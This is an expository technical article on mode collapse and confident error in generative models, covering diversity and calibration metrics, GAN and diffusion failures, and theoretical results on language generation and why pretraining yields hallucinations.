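# Causes of mode collapse and confident error in generative models

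## What the two failures are and how they are measured

A generative model is a program trained on many examples to produce new text, images or other data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the most familiar kind. Two failures recur in generative models. In mode collapse, a model's outputs cover far fewer of the valid possibilities than its data or task calls for. For example, a user might ask for a hundred stories and find that most of them share a plot. In confident error, a model gives high probability to a false output, or states a falsehood without any sign of doubt. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both a plausible but false statement from a language model and an image feature that the training data never contained.

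### A distribution over outputs

A generative model is, mathematically, a probability distribution. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe its aim as approximating an unknown distribution, the one that produced the training data, with a distribution whose parameters training can adjust. A language model builds its distribution out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

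$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs.

In an invented example, people given the prompt "Name a season of the year" choose each season 25% of the time. A model answers "summer" 70% of the time and each of the other three seasons 10% of the time. A mode is a cluster of similar outputs that has much of the probability. "Summer", "Summer!" and "I'd say summer" are different strings of tokens but belong to one cluster.

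Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is 2 bits for the people and 1.36 bits for the model. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of choices, which is 4 for the people and about 2.6 for the model.

A user can widen or narrow the distribution without retraining by changing the sampling temperature $T$, which divides every score before the softmax. In the example, this has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. At $T = 0.5$ "summer" rises from 70% to 94%, and at $T = 2$ it falls to 47%. Raising the temperature has less effect when the distribution is already narrow. If the model had started with 99.7% on "summer" and 0.1% on each other season, doubling the temperature would still leave "summer" at 91%, so a user could think the setting does nothing.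 The undated web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* calls temperature useless in models that have gone through preference training, saying that the distribution is the same at every setting, which is an overstatement if taken literally.

Comparing two distributions takes another quantity, the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and otherwise its value can depend on their order. Let $p$ be the even split and $q$ a model that gives 33% each to spring, summer and autumn and 1% to winter. Then $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is 0.86 bits and $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is only 0.35. If the model never answered "winter", and so missed that mode entirely, the first would be infinite and the second only 0.42 bits.

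### How a language model gets its distribution

Training happens in stages, and any of them can reshape the distribution. In pretraining, developers produce a base model by adjusting the network to raise the probability of the token that comes next in a huge collection of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process unusually fully, with data and intermediate models released for every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and the one after that used 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text that the model can handle.

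Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate chosen example answers. Preference training comes next. Its original form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and further training raises the probability of answers that the reward model scores highly. A KL penalty usually keeps the result close to a fixed earlier model, called the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. In the newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether each answer is right, for instance by running the model's code against tests.

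Lambert shows the combined effect with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush and then went on to executive orders, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered in two sentences. Developers therefore want some narrowing.

Researchers can use Olmo 3 to measure the same model family before and after each training stage. Its Think version went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, while RL-Zero went straight from the base model to RLVR.

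### What counts as mode collapse

Calling a model's answers "too narrow" requires a standard of comparison. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) takes the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divides the model's value by that of the population it should resemble. For the seasons, the probability is $0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.52$ for the model and 0.25 among people, a ratio of about 2.1. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means the opposite fault, over-dispersion. On programming problems, the paper's four models started with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, so both faults occur. *Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook* (2026) uses "mode collapse" in a similar sense for image models that concentrate probability on a small subset of plausible outcomes and under-represent the rest.

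A collapsed model may still be able to produce the outputs that seem to be missing. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models and found that models whose poems are often repetitive could still produce novel ones when sampled at that scale. The unusual poems had become so improbable that someone who asks for three poems will probably not see one.

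The same paper cites studies of *model* collapse as evidence of how researchers regard *mode* collapse, which is a common mistake. Model collapse is the degradation of successive models trained on the outputs of earlier ones, whereas mode collapse can occur in a single model that was never trained on synthetic data. Even specialists define model collapse inconsistently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, only one of which (the disappearance or blurring of modes in the real data) is sometimes called mode collapse.

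Repetition within one text is a separate problem from repetition across samples. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) described how decoding methods that search for the most probable continuation produce bland or looping text. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) tested a language model of that period with such decoding and counted 43% repeated word sequences, against 0.5% in human writing. A model could avoid every loop and still write the same fluent story each time, which only a comparison across samples would reveal.

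Mode collapse is hardest to distinguish from a useful loss of variety, in which a model stops giving wrong answers. For example, a base model might answer a sum with 12, 14, 15 and 41, while its post-trained successor always gives the correct answer, 14. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of all answers and then of the correct answers alone. Among correct answers, 83% of the loss persisted on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, and under 10% on HumanEval, a programming test. A raw drop in diversity is hard to interpret without this split. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) counts diversity only where it widens the set of valid, useful outputs.

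### Measuring variety

The oldest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total. Consider two pairs of sentences:

- "A storm sank the ship." / "The vessel went down in a gale."
- "The ship sank in June." / "The ship sank in July."

All ten two-word runs in the first pair are different, so it gets the maximum score of 1. Five of the eight runs in the second pair are different, so it scores 0.63. Yet the first pair describes the same event twice, while the second contains two incompatible claims.

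Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. A second neural network converts each text to a vector, so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs. Karouzos and colleagues computed both the word-based score and embedding distance on sixteen answers per prompt. On creative-writing prompts, the word-based score (adjusted for length) rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in the Think version, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories used more varied words but had more similar content, so a study using only the word-based score would have reported a gain in diversity.

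Embedding distance can also miss differences in opinion, because texts on the same subject can have similar embeddings even when they disagree. On questions about contested values, Karouzos and colleagues found that embedding distance had dropped by 78% in the Think version, but a classifier that detects contradictions still found more contradiction than agreement between answers. They could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real plurality of views or incoherence.

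For a more readable number, Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of a population gives its effective number of species. The calculation starts from a table $K$ of similarities between $n$ outputs, with 1 for identical pairs and 0 for wholly dissimilar ones. Dividing the table by $n$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are never negative and sum to one, so they can stand in for the species frequencies:

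$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

If four answers form two pairs of identical answers, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is 2. If three are identical and one is different, the eigenvalues are ¾, ¼, 0 and 0, and the score is 1.75. Friedman and Dieng advise pairing the score with a measure of quality, because nonsense can be very diverse. The score also misses whatever the similarity function misses. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measures diversity more directly, by labeling each story with attributes such as its location and computing the entropy of the labels.

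When answers can be checked, pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never the other half, while another solves every problem half the time. Both score 50% with one attempt, but with sixteen attempts the first still scores 50% and the second scores nearly 100%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues measured 56% accuracy per attempt for the Olmo 3 base model and 93% for the post-trained Think version, but with sixteen attempts every version reached 94–97%. Post-training had mostly raised the probability of answers the base model could already produce. Raising the probability of likely outputs at the expense of the rest is called sharpening.

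### Confident error and calibration

Confidence has at least three meanings for a language model, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes. The first is the probability the model assigns to its output. This is always available but hard to interpret, because an answer of four tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of only 0.66, and paraphrases of the same answer divide the total between them. The second is confidence stated in words, such as "I am 80% sure". The third is behaviour, which includes hedging and whether the model answers or declines to (abstention).

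These can disagree within one model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal that tracked accuracy well but was nearly orthogonal to the direction that governs stated confidence. Researchers disagree about which kind of confidence is more trustworthy, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same. A claim that a model is overconfident therefore needs to specify which signal was measured.

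A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate: among answers with confidence 0.8, 80% are right. The usual summary, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sets out, is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

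Suppose that a model answers 100 questions. Sixty answers have an average confidence of 0.90, and 42 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.70. Forty have an average confidence of 0.60, and 30 are right, an accuracy of 0.75. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.18$$

Calibration error can be low even when a model's confidence is inaccurate or uninformative. If all the answers in the example are put in one bin, average confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.72. The error falls to 0.06 because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in the other. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.72 would have zero error, but its confidence would not help anyone tell good answers from bad.

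Even a perfectly calibrated model would make some confident errors, getting six of those sixty high-confidence answers wrong. This model got eighteen wrong, and the extra twelve are due to miscalibration. Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports on nine recent model families, which they checked as an illustration and not as a full survey.

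### Narrow or varied, right or wrong

A model's answers can vary because a question has many good answers, so variation does not by itself indicate uncertainty. Answers can also agree and still be wrong. Experiments on Olmo 3 by Karouzos and colleagues produced all four combinations of varied or matching answers that were right or wrong.

The Think version was narrow but usually right on school mathematics. Its sixteen answers per problem amounted to about 1.3 effectively different ones, and 93% of its answers were correct.

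Mode collapse and confident error occur together on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. Taking the majority among sixteen answers usually improves a model's accuracy, but here it lowered accuracy for every version tested because the samples converged on the misconception. This narrowing makes the error harder to detect by asking the model again.

The base model wrote correct programs that varied in structure. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, its solutions that passed the tests had an average structural distance of 0.89, where 1 means no shared structure.

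Answers that were both varied and wrong appeared when Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think version from reasoning before it answered mathematics problems. Accuracy fell and the final answers agreed with each other less, which they attributed to a variety of wrong answers, although embedding distance hardly changed. Such answers can still be confident errors in one sense of the term. For example, a model may give a different year each time it is asked when an obscure village church was built, without ever hedging. It then states each year as fact even though it assigns no single year much probability.

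## Missing valid outputs or inventing invalid ones

A model that fails to match its target distribution gives some outputs too little probability and others too much, because the total is always one. It drops a mode when it gives too little to a whole cluster of valid outputs, and it invents invalid outputs when it gives too much to ones the target would almost never produce. A model can do both, but training can push it towards one fault or the other.

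### Fitting one peak to two

Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two Gaussians (bell curves) centred at −3 and +3, each with variance 1. The model is a single Gaussian with an adjustable mean and variance. It cannot have two peaks, so the best fit depends on how training measures the mismatch.

One option is the forward KL, which is the KL divergence with the target $p$ first and the model $q$ second. It splits into two terms:

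$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\ln p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\ln q(x)]$$

Training cannot change the first term, so minimising the forward KL means raising the average log-probability the model gives to real examples. Pretraining does this for a language model. The best-fitting Gaussian has the target's mean and variance, which are 0 and $1 + 3^2 = 10$. Its density is highest at 0, in the trough between the target's two peaks. This Gaussian puts 25% of its probability between −1 and 1, where the target has 2.3%.

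The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, averages over the model's own outputs instead. Its best fit matches one peak almost exactly, for example with mean 3 and variance 1. Around that peak the target's density is half the model's, so the log-ratio is close to $\ln 2$ for nearly every output and the divergence is about $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The missing peak adds nothing more because the model almost never produces an output there.

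| Fitted model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |

These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms; one bit is $\ln 2$ nats. A mixture of two Gaussians could bring both measures to zero, so the order of the two distributions matters only when the model does not match its target exactly. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning is usually reverse KL, although its effect also depends on the reward.

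### Collapse in generative adversarial networks

Researchers first studied mode collapse in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of image generator. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into images, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. Updates to the discriminator raise the following quantity, and updates to the generator lower it:

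$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\ln(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

If the discriminator were perfect at every step, the generator would minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that is zero only when the generated and real distributions match. Finding the perfect discriminator after every update would take far too long, so in practice training alternates between small updates to each network. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) attributes mode collapse to this shortcut. Against any fixed discriminator, the best generator puts all its probability on the image with the highest score, so each generator update is a partial step towards producing a single image.

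For example, suppose that half of the real images show cats and half show dogs, and that the generator currently makes only cats. The best discriminator gives each image the score $p/(p + p_G)$, where $p$ and $p_G$ are its probabilities among real and generated images. Cats score $0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3$ and dogs score $0.5/(0.5 + 0) = 1$. If the generator switches entirely to dogs, the scores swap, which pushes it back toward cats. With an even mix, every image would score ½ and the generator couldn't raise its score by changing the mix, but updates that are too large keep overshooting this point. Metz and colleagues compare the cycle to rock-paper-scissors, where alternating updates also fail to settle.

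The discriminator also gets little information about variety, because it scores images one at a time. A face that the generator produces in every batch can look as real as one that it produces once. The discriminator can learn to mark down a particular face for appearing too often, but only over many updates, and a network of limited size cannot do this for every possible face. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) summarises a theoretical result that, against a discriminator of size $n$, a generator can come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible loss with only on the order of $n \log n / \epsilon^2$ different images. A nearly optimal loss is therefore not evidence that the generator's images are varied.

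Metz and colleagues tried to stop the cycling by "unrolling" the discriminator. Before each generator update, they simulated several future discriminator updates and calculated the generator's gradient through them, so the gradient reflected how the discriminator would likely respond to a collapse. They first tested this on eight Gaussians arranged in a ring. An ordinary GAN moved between the Gaussians, covering only one at a time, while a GAN with ten unrolling steps covered all eight.

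A harder test used images made of three handwritten digits, which gave 1,000 combinations to cover. When the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, ten unrolling steps raised the average number of combinations covered from 30.6 to 327.2. When it was half the generator's size, they raised the average from 628.0 to 817.4. Doubling the discriminator's relative size without unrolling helped more (from 30.6 to 628.0), which suggests that the discriminator's capacity mattered at least as much as the cycling.

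Arora and Zhang then asked how many different images well-regarded GANs could produce. Their test relies on the birthday paradox, the fact that in a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Similarly, if a sample of $s$ images has an even chance of containing a duplicate, the generator can probably produce only about $s^2$ distinct images. A program picked out the 20 most similar pairs in each sample, and the researchers checked them for near-duplicates.

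For two GANs trained on celebrity faces, about 400 samples were enough to find duplicates, which implies at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000-plus images in the training set. A third GAN, ALI, needed about 1,000 samples, which implies about a million faces. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, the best GAN of the time needed 500 samples for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars, which implies about 2,500 distinct cars. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the GANs had not simply memorised the data. The test can underestimate the total if a few images are very common, but that would itself be a kind of collapse.

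People who judge GANs by looking at a few samples can easily overlook missing modes. Metz and colleagues point out that dropping modes often makes samples look better, because the generator can devote its capacity to the most typical images. A GAN whose outputs lack variety can still produce invalid ones. Arora and Zhang examined 900 bedroom images from a GAN and found that 43 were corrupted by the same pattern of noise.

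### Diffusion models and the gaps between modes

Diffusion models have since become the standard image generators, and their best-known errors are invalid outputs, such as images of hands with six fingers. To train one, developers add noise to images in many small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, a program starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise the network predicts. The prediction is equivalent to an estimate of the score, $s(x) = \nabla_x \ln p(x)$, the direction in which images become more probable.

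For the target with peaks at −3 and +3, the score is $-x + 3\tanh(3x)$. At $x = -0.5$ it is −2.2, which pushes a sample towards the left peak, and at $x = 0.5$ it is +2.2, which pushes a sample towards the right one. The change of direction becomes more abrupt as the peaks get narrower.

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on a mixture of three narrow Gaussians, centred at 1, 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Halfway between neighbouring peaks, the mixture's true score jumps from about −190 to +190 within a distance of 0.02. The network learned a smoother function, which left a region where the push towards either peak was too weak. Some of the 100 million samples it generated landed between the peaks, where the target distribution has almost no probability. The researchers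 call this mode interpolation. It became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps or a wider gap between peaks, and in a grid of 25 Gaussians it occurred only between nearest neighbours.

Replacing the network's estimate with the true score eliminated the interpolation. This is strong evidence that the network's smoothing of the score caused it, at least for Gaussians. The same check isn't possible for photographs because nobody has a formula for their true score.

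The evidence is less direct for images. Aithal and colleagues made a dataset in which each picture could contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon, but never two of the same shape. About 5% of the trained model's pictures repeated a shape. Here the model interpolated in its internal representation, where pictures with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. The team also trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background. It still produced hands with missing or extra fingers, so blocked views of hands in the training data cannot be the whole explanation.

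Samples that end up in a gap have a distinctive history. At each denoising step, the program can calculate what the finished image would be if it removed all the predicted noise at once. For valid samples this prediction settles down before the end, while for invented ones it keeps changing. Aithal and colleagues used the variance of the prediction as a detector:

| Dataset | Invented samples removed | Valid samples kept |
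|---|---|---|
| Three Gaussians | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 Gaussians | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The result for hands comes from about 130 images labelled by eye, and it is much less useful than it may look. If 50 of 1,000 generated hands were malformed, the detector would remove 40 of them along with about 180 good ones.

*Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang et al., 2025) offers a different explanation, which is that the network generates each part of an image too independently of the rest. Each training image showed four digits, with the top two adding up to the same total as the bottom two. Four random digits satisfy this rule 6.7% of the time. Images from a U-Net, a common image network, satisfied it only 20.6% of the time, although most of their digits were individually well formed. When the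 researchers measured which pixels influenced the network's output for one digit, over 75% of the influence came from that digit's own corner.

A transformer reached about 90% on the same task, largely by memorising. The researchers had held out 200 of the 670 valid combinations from training, and under 0.5% of either model's pictures showed one of them. The transformer mostly missed valid combinations, while the other model mostly invented invalid ones.

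### Guidance: less variety for a closer match

Users usually want an image that matches a prompt $c$. Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in 2022, strengthens the match by exaggerating the difference that the prompt makes to the score:

$$\tilde{s}(x) = s(x \mid c) + w\,[\,s(x \mid c) - s(x)\,]$$

The network estimates both scores, one with the prompt and one without it, and the user chooses the weight $w$. By Bayes' rule, the bracket equals the gradient of $\ln p(c \mid x)$, the log-probability that an image $x$ would have the description $c$. The guided score therefore belongs to a distribution proportional to $p(x \mid c)\,p(c \mid x)^w$. (Sampling follows this distribution only approximately, because the program applies the formula separately at each noise level.)

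Suppose images for the prompt "a dog" are 40% clear portraits, 35% dogs in motion and 25% dogs half hidden behind furniture, and that $p(c \mid x)$ is 0.95, 0.6 and 0.3 for these groups. With $w = 2$, the shares become 71%, 25% and 4%. The images match the prompt better on average, but very few show half-hidden dogs.

Guidance makes images match the prompt better, so it can also remove some malformed images, if they are hard to recognise as what the prompt describes. But an image can match the prompt and still show something that couldn't exist. Guidance does little about a hand with six fingers, for example, because it is still obviously a hand.

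### Generating without errors

Theorists have studied whether a generator must choose between validity and breadth even with unlimited data. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) sets up the question as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, and could stand for all grammatical sentences or all true statements. The algorithm has a countable, possibly infinite, list of candidate languages and can check whether any string belongs to any candidate. An adversary secretly picks one candidate, $K$, and reveals its strings one by one in any order, eventually including every string. After each example, the algorithm must output a string it has not yet seen, and it gets no feedback on whether that string was valid. It succeeds if, after some finite time, all its outputs belong to $K$.

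Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list. This was surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown that identifying $K$ is impossible for most interesting lists. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) gives a short description of the algorithm. The algorithm builds a chain of candidates that fit all the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and outputs a string from far down the chain. Eventually $K$ itself is in the chain, and every candidate after it is a subset of $K$, so any string from those candidates belongs to $K$.

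The price of this caution is breadth. Let the strings be the positive whole numbers, and let the candidates be:

- the full language, which contains every number
- for each $m$, a thin language, which contains the numbers from 1 to $m$ and all powers of two

An algorithm that outputs only new powers of two never makes a mistake, since every candidate language contains them. But if $K$ is the full language, the algorithm misses almost all of it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed the same pattern in their algorithm, which starts too broad and later narrows to a possibly tiny part of $K$. They left open whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

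### Why full breadth conflicts with validity

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered this for a large class of generators. In their main setting, the examples are drawn at random from a distribution that gives positive probability to every string in $K$ and to no others. A generator is consistent if the chance that it can produce anything outside the unseen part of $K$ goes to zero as the examples accumulate. It has breadth if the chance that it can produce *every* unseen string of $K$ goes to one. They relate these conditions to KL divergence, since a missed string makes the forward KL infinite and an invalid one makes the reverse KL infinite.

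They proved that no generator in the class can achieve both for any list on which identification is impossible. The class consists of generators for which a program can determine whether a given string is a possible output, and it includes any generator that writes one token at a time. If such a generator's possible outputs matched $K$ exactly, an algorithm could solve Gold's problem by comparing them with the candidates to identify $K$, which is impossible for these lists. Later work by Charikar and Pabbaraju, among others, extended the impossibility result beyond this class.

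In the number example with an adversary, the adversary reveals the numbers from 1 to 100 and then only powers of two. If $K$ is the thin language for $m = 100$, a generator with both properties must eventually narrow its range to exactly that language. Once it does, the adversary reveals the numbers up to 200 and returns to powers of two until the generator narrows again. Repeating this forever reveals every number, so $K$ was the full language all along, and the generator was far too narrow infinitely many times.

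Kalavasis and colleagues also considered two slightly weaker requirements. The first lets a generator permanently miss any finite number of strings. The second lets it both miss and invent strings, as long as its range stays closer to $K$ than to any other candidate. Both are still impossible to meet for generators in their class whose range eventually stops changing.

Breadth can be guaranteed under a still weaker requirement, that the algorithm eventually output a fixed positive share of $K$. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) proves this, measuring the share over longer and longer initial stretches of an ordered list of the strings in $K$. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, raised the guaranteed share to one half. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary can always reveal about half of the strings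 first.

In the example, an algorithm can guess a number just above each new number that is not a power of two. If $K$ is thin, such numbers stop appearing, so the algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes. If $K$ is the full language, such numbers keep appearing and the algorithm's coverage keeps growing. The impossibility results don't apply because the algorithm never settles on a fixed range.

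A generator may take extremely long to produce a valid string. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) gave each string a deadline based on its position in the list of strings, and counted it only if the generator produced it in time. For some lists of languages, a generator that eventually stops making errors is then not guaranteed to produce any positive share of the valid strings on time, however generous the deadlines. The adversary can keep revealing powers of two until the deadlines have passed. The guarantee of one half returns if the generator may make errors forever, at a rate that shrinks to zero, and the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to position.

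However, tolerating errors does not always increase breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) constructs an uncountable collection of languages for which an algorithm can eventually stop making errors, but no algorithm can guarantee that it will cover more than a zero share of the target language at any error rate.

### How negative examples remove the conflict

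An algorithm can eventually determine from valid strings that a candidate language is too small, because it will see a string that the candidate lacks. But it can never be certain from such examples that a candidate is too large. If $K$ is a thin language, every example the algorithm sees also fits the full language.

Negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid, solve this problem. The label "101 is invalid" rules out the full language and every thin language for $m \geq 101$. More generally, each wrong candidate differs from $K$ on at least one string, and the label on that string rules it out. An algorithm that always picks the first candidate on the list that fits all the labels so far will eventually reach $K$ and stay there, after which it can generate exactly the valid strings. Gold established this for identification, and Kalavasis and colleagues extended it to generation.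 They showed that with both valid and invalid examples, consistency and breadth are compatible for every countable list, and the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples.

They take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback. The support is limited because the theorem requires correct labels that eventually cover every string, while people comparing two chatbot answers report which one they prefer. A preference for one false answer over another does not show whether either is valid.

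### From infinite languages to trained networks

The definitions of Kalavasis and colleagues fit real language models poorly. A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from its full distribution can in principle produce any string. Under these definitions, such a model always has breadth and is never consistent, whatever its training. A model that answers "winter" once in a billion attempts would count as covering winter. Users care about how much probability a model gives to valid and invalid outputs, which the theorem does not measure.

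The impossibility results also depend on not knowing how the examples were chosen. Suppose someone draws examples at random, and under the full language at least 10% of draws would be numbers above 100 that are not powers of two. The probability of seeing no such number in 100 draws from the full language is at most about 0.00003, so their absence would be strong evidence for the thin language, even without a negative label. The theorem still holds because it allows distributions in which the examples that distinguish the two languages are arbitrarily rare. It is therefore more relevant to obscure facts than to grammar, which almost every sentence illustrates.

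The positive results guarantee valid output only eventually, which can require an impossible amount of data. In *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) calculated how many examples guarantee valid output from then on. For regular languages, which simple machines called finite automata can recognise, the number can grow double-exponentially with the number of candidate languages. Their general bound for three candidates, each with a five-state automaton and a two-letter alphabet, is $2^{125}$ examples. For context-free languages, a richer class that includes simple programming-language grammars, no program can calculate a sufficient number even for two candidates. Trained networks generate fluent text from far less data, so they must benefit from regularities that these worst-case results don't take into account.

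The theory also assumes that every training example is valid, but real training text contains falsehoods. Kalavasis and colleagues' definition of hallucination explicitly excludes errors copied from the data.

For real models too, text that contains only valid statements is weak evidence about where validity ends, especially for rare facts. The theorems do not imply that a real model must lose some variety whenever it gains accuracy. Kleinberg and Wei point to experiments in which training reduced both faults together, and Ganju and colleagues suggest that the prediction of inevitable mode collapse is increasingly inconsistent with practice. A theory has to work with probabilities and finite data to predict how often a pretrained model should be wrong.

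## Why pretraining produces errors and how well base models express doubt

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why pretraining produces errors. Like the theorems on language generation, it assumes that all the training text is valid, but it bounds how often a model errs rather than establishing whether it can err at all. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The revision keeps the argument about pretraining and adds experiments on how benchmarks reward guessing.

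### From generating text to classifying it

The argument is that a language model can be used to classify text as valid or erroneous, so if that classification is hard, generating only valid text must be hard too.

A finite set of plausible outputs can be divided into valid outputs $V$ and errors $E$. A biography with one false date counts as an error. Training text follows a distribution $p$ that gives errors no probability. The model has its own distribution $\hat{p}$, and its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the total probability that $\hat{p}$ gives to $E$.

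Now suppose that someone tosses a coin. On heads they draw an example from the training distribution, and on tails they pick an error from $E$ at random, each with equal probability. The classifier has to decide whether the example is valid. Kalai and colleagues use a simple rule, which is to call an example valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of examples that this rule gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then

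$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The classifier wrongly accepts an error when the model gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$. The coin-tossing test produces each error with probability $1/(2|E|)$, so the model generates any wrongly accepted error more than twice as often as the test does.

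The classifier wrongly rejects valid text when the model gives that text a probability of $1/|E|$ or less. If $b$ is the share of training text rejected this way, these rejections add $b/2$ to the misclassification rate, because the test draws training text half the time. The model's outputs fall at or below the same threshold with a probability that differs from $b$ by $\delta$. Valid text accounts for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, since there are at most $|V|$ valid outputs, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest, at least $b - \delta - |V|/|E|$, must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

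The term $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. In the version of the theorem with prompts, it is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates (ignoring leap years) and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so the term is at least 1 and the bound gives no information.

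### Why the training loss keeps δ small

If $T$ is the set of outputs above the threshold, then $\delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|$. A small $\delta$ is a much weaker requirement than the calibration that ECE measures, because $\delta$ compares two totals at a single threshold. A model that gave every plausible output the same probability would have a $\delta$ of zero without having learned anything. Anyone with the training text and generated samples can estimate $\delta$ by comparing the fraction of each that is above the threshold.

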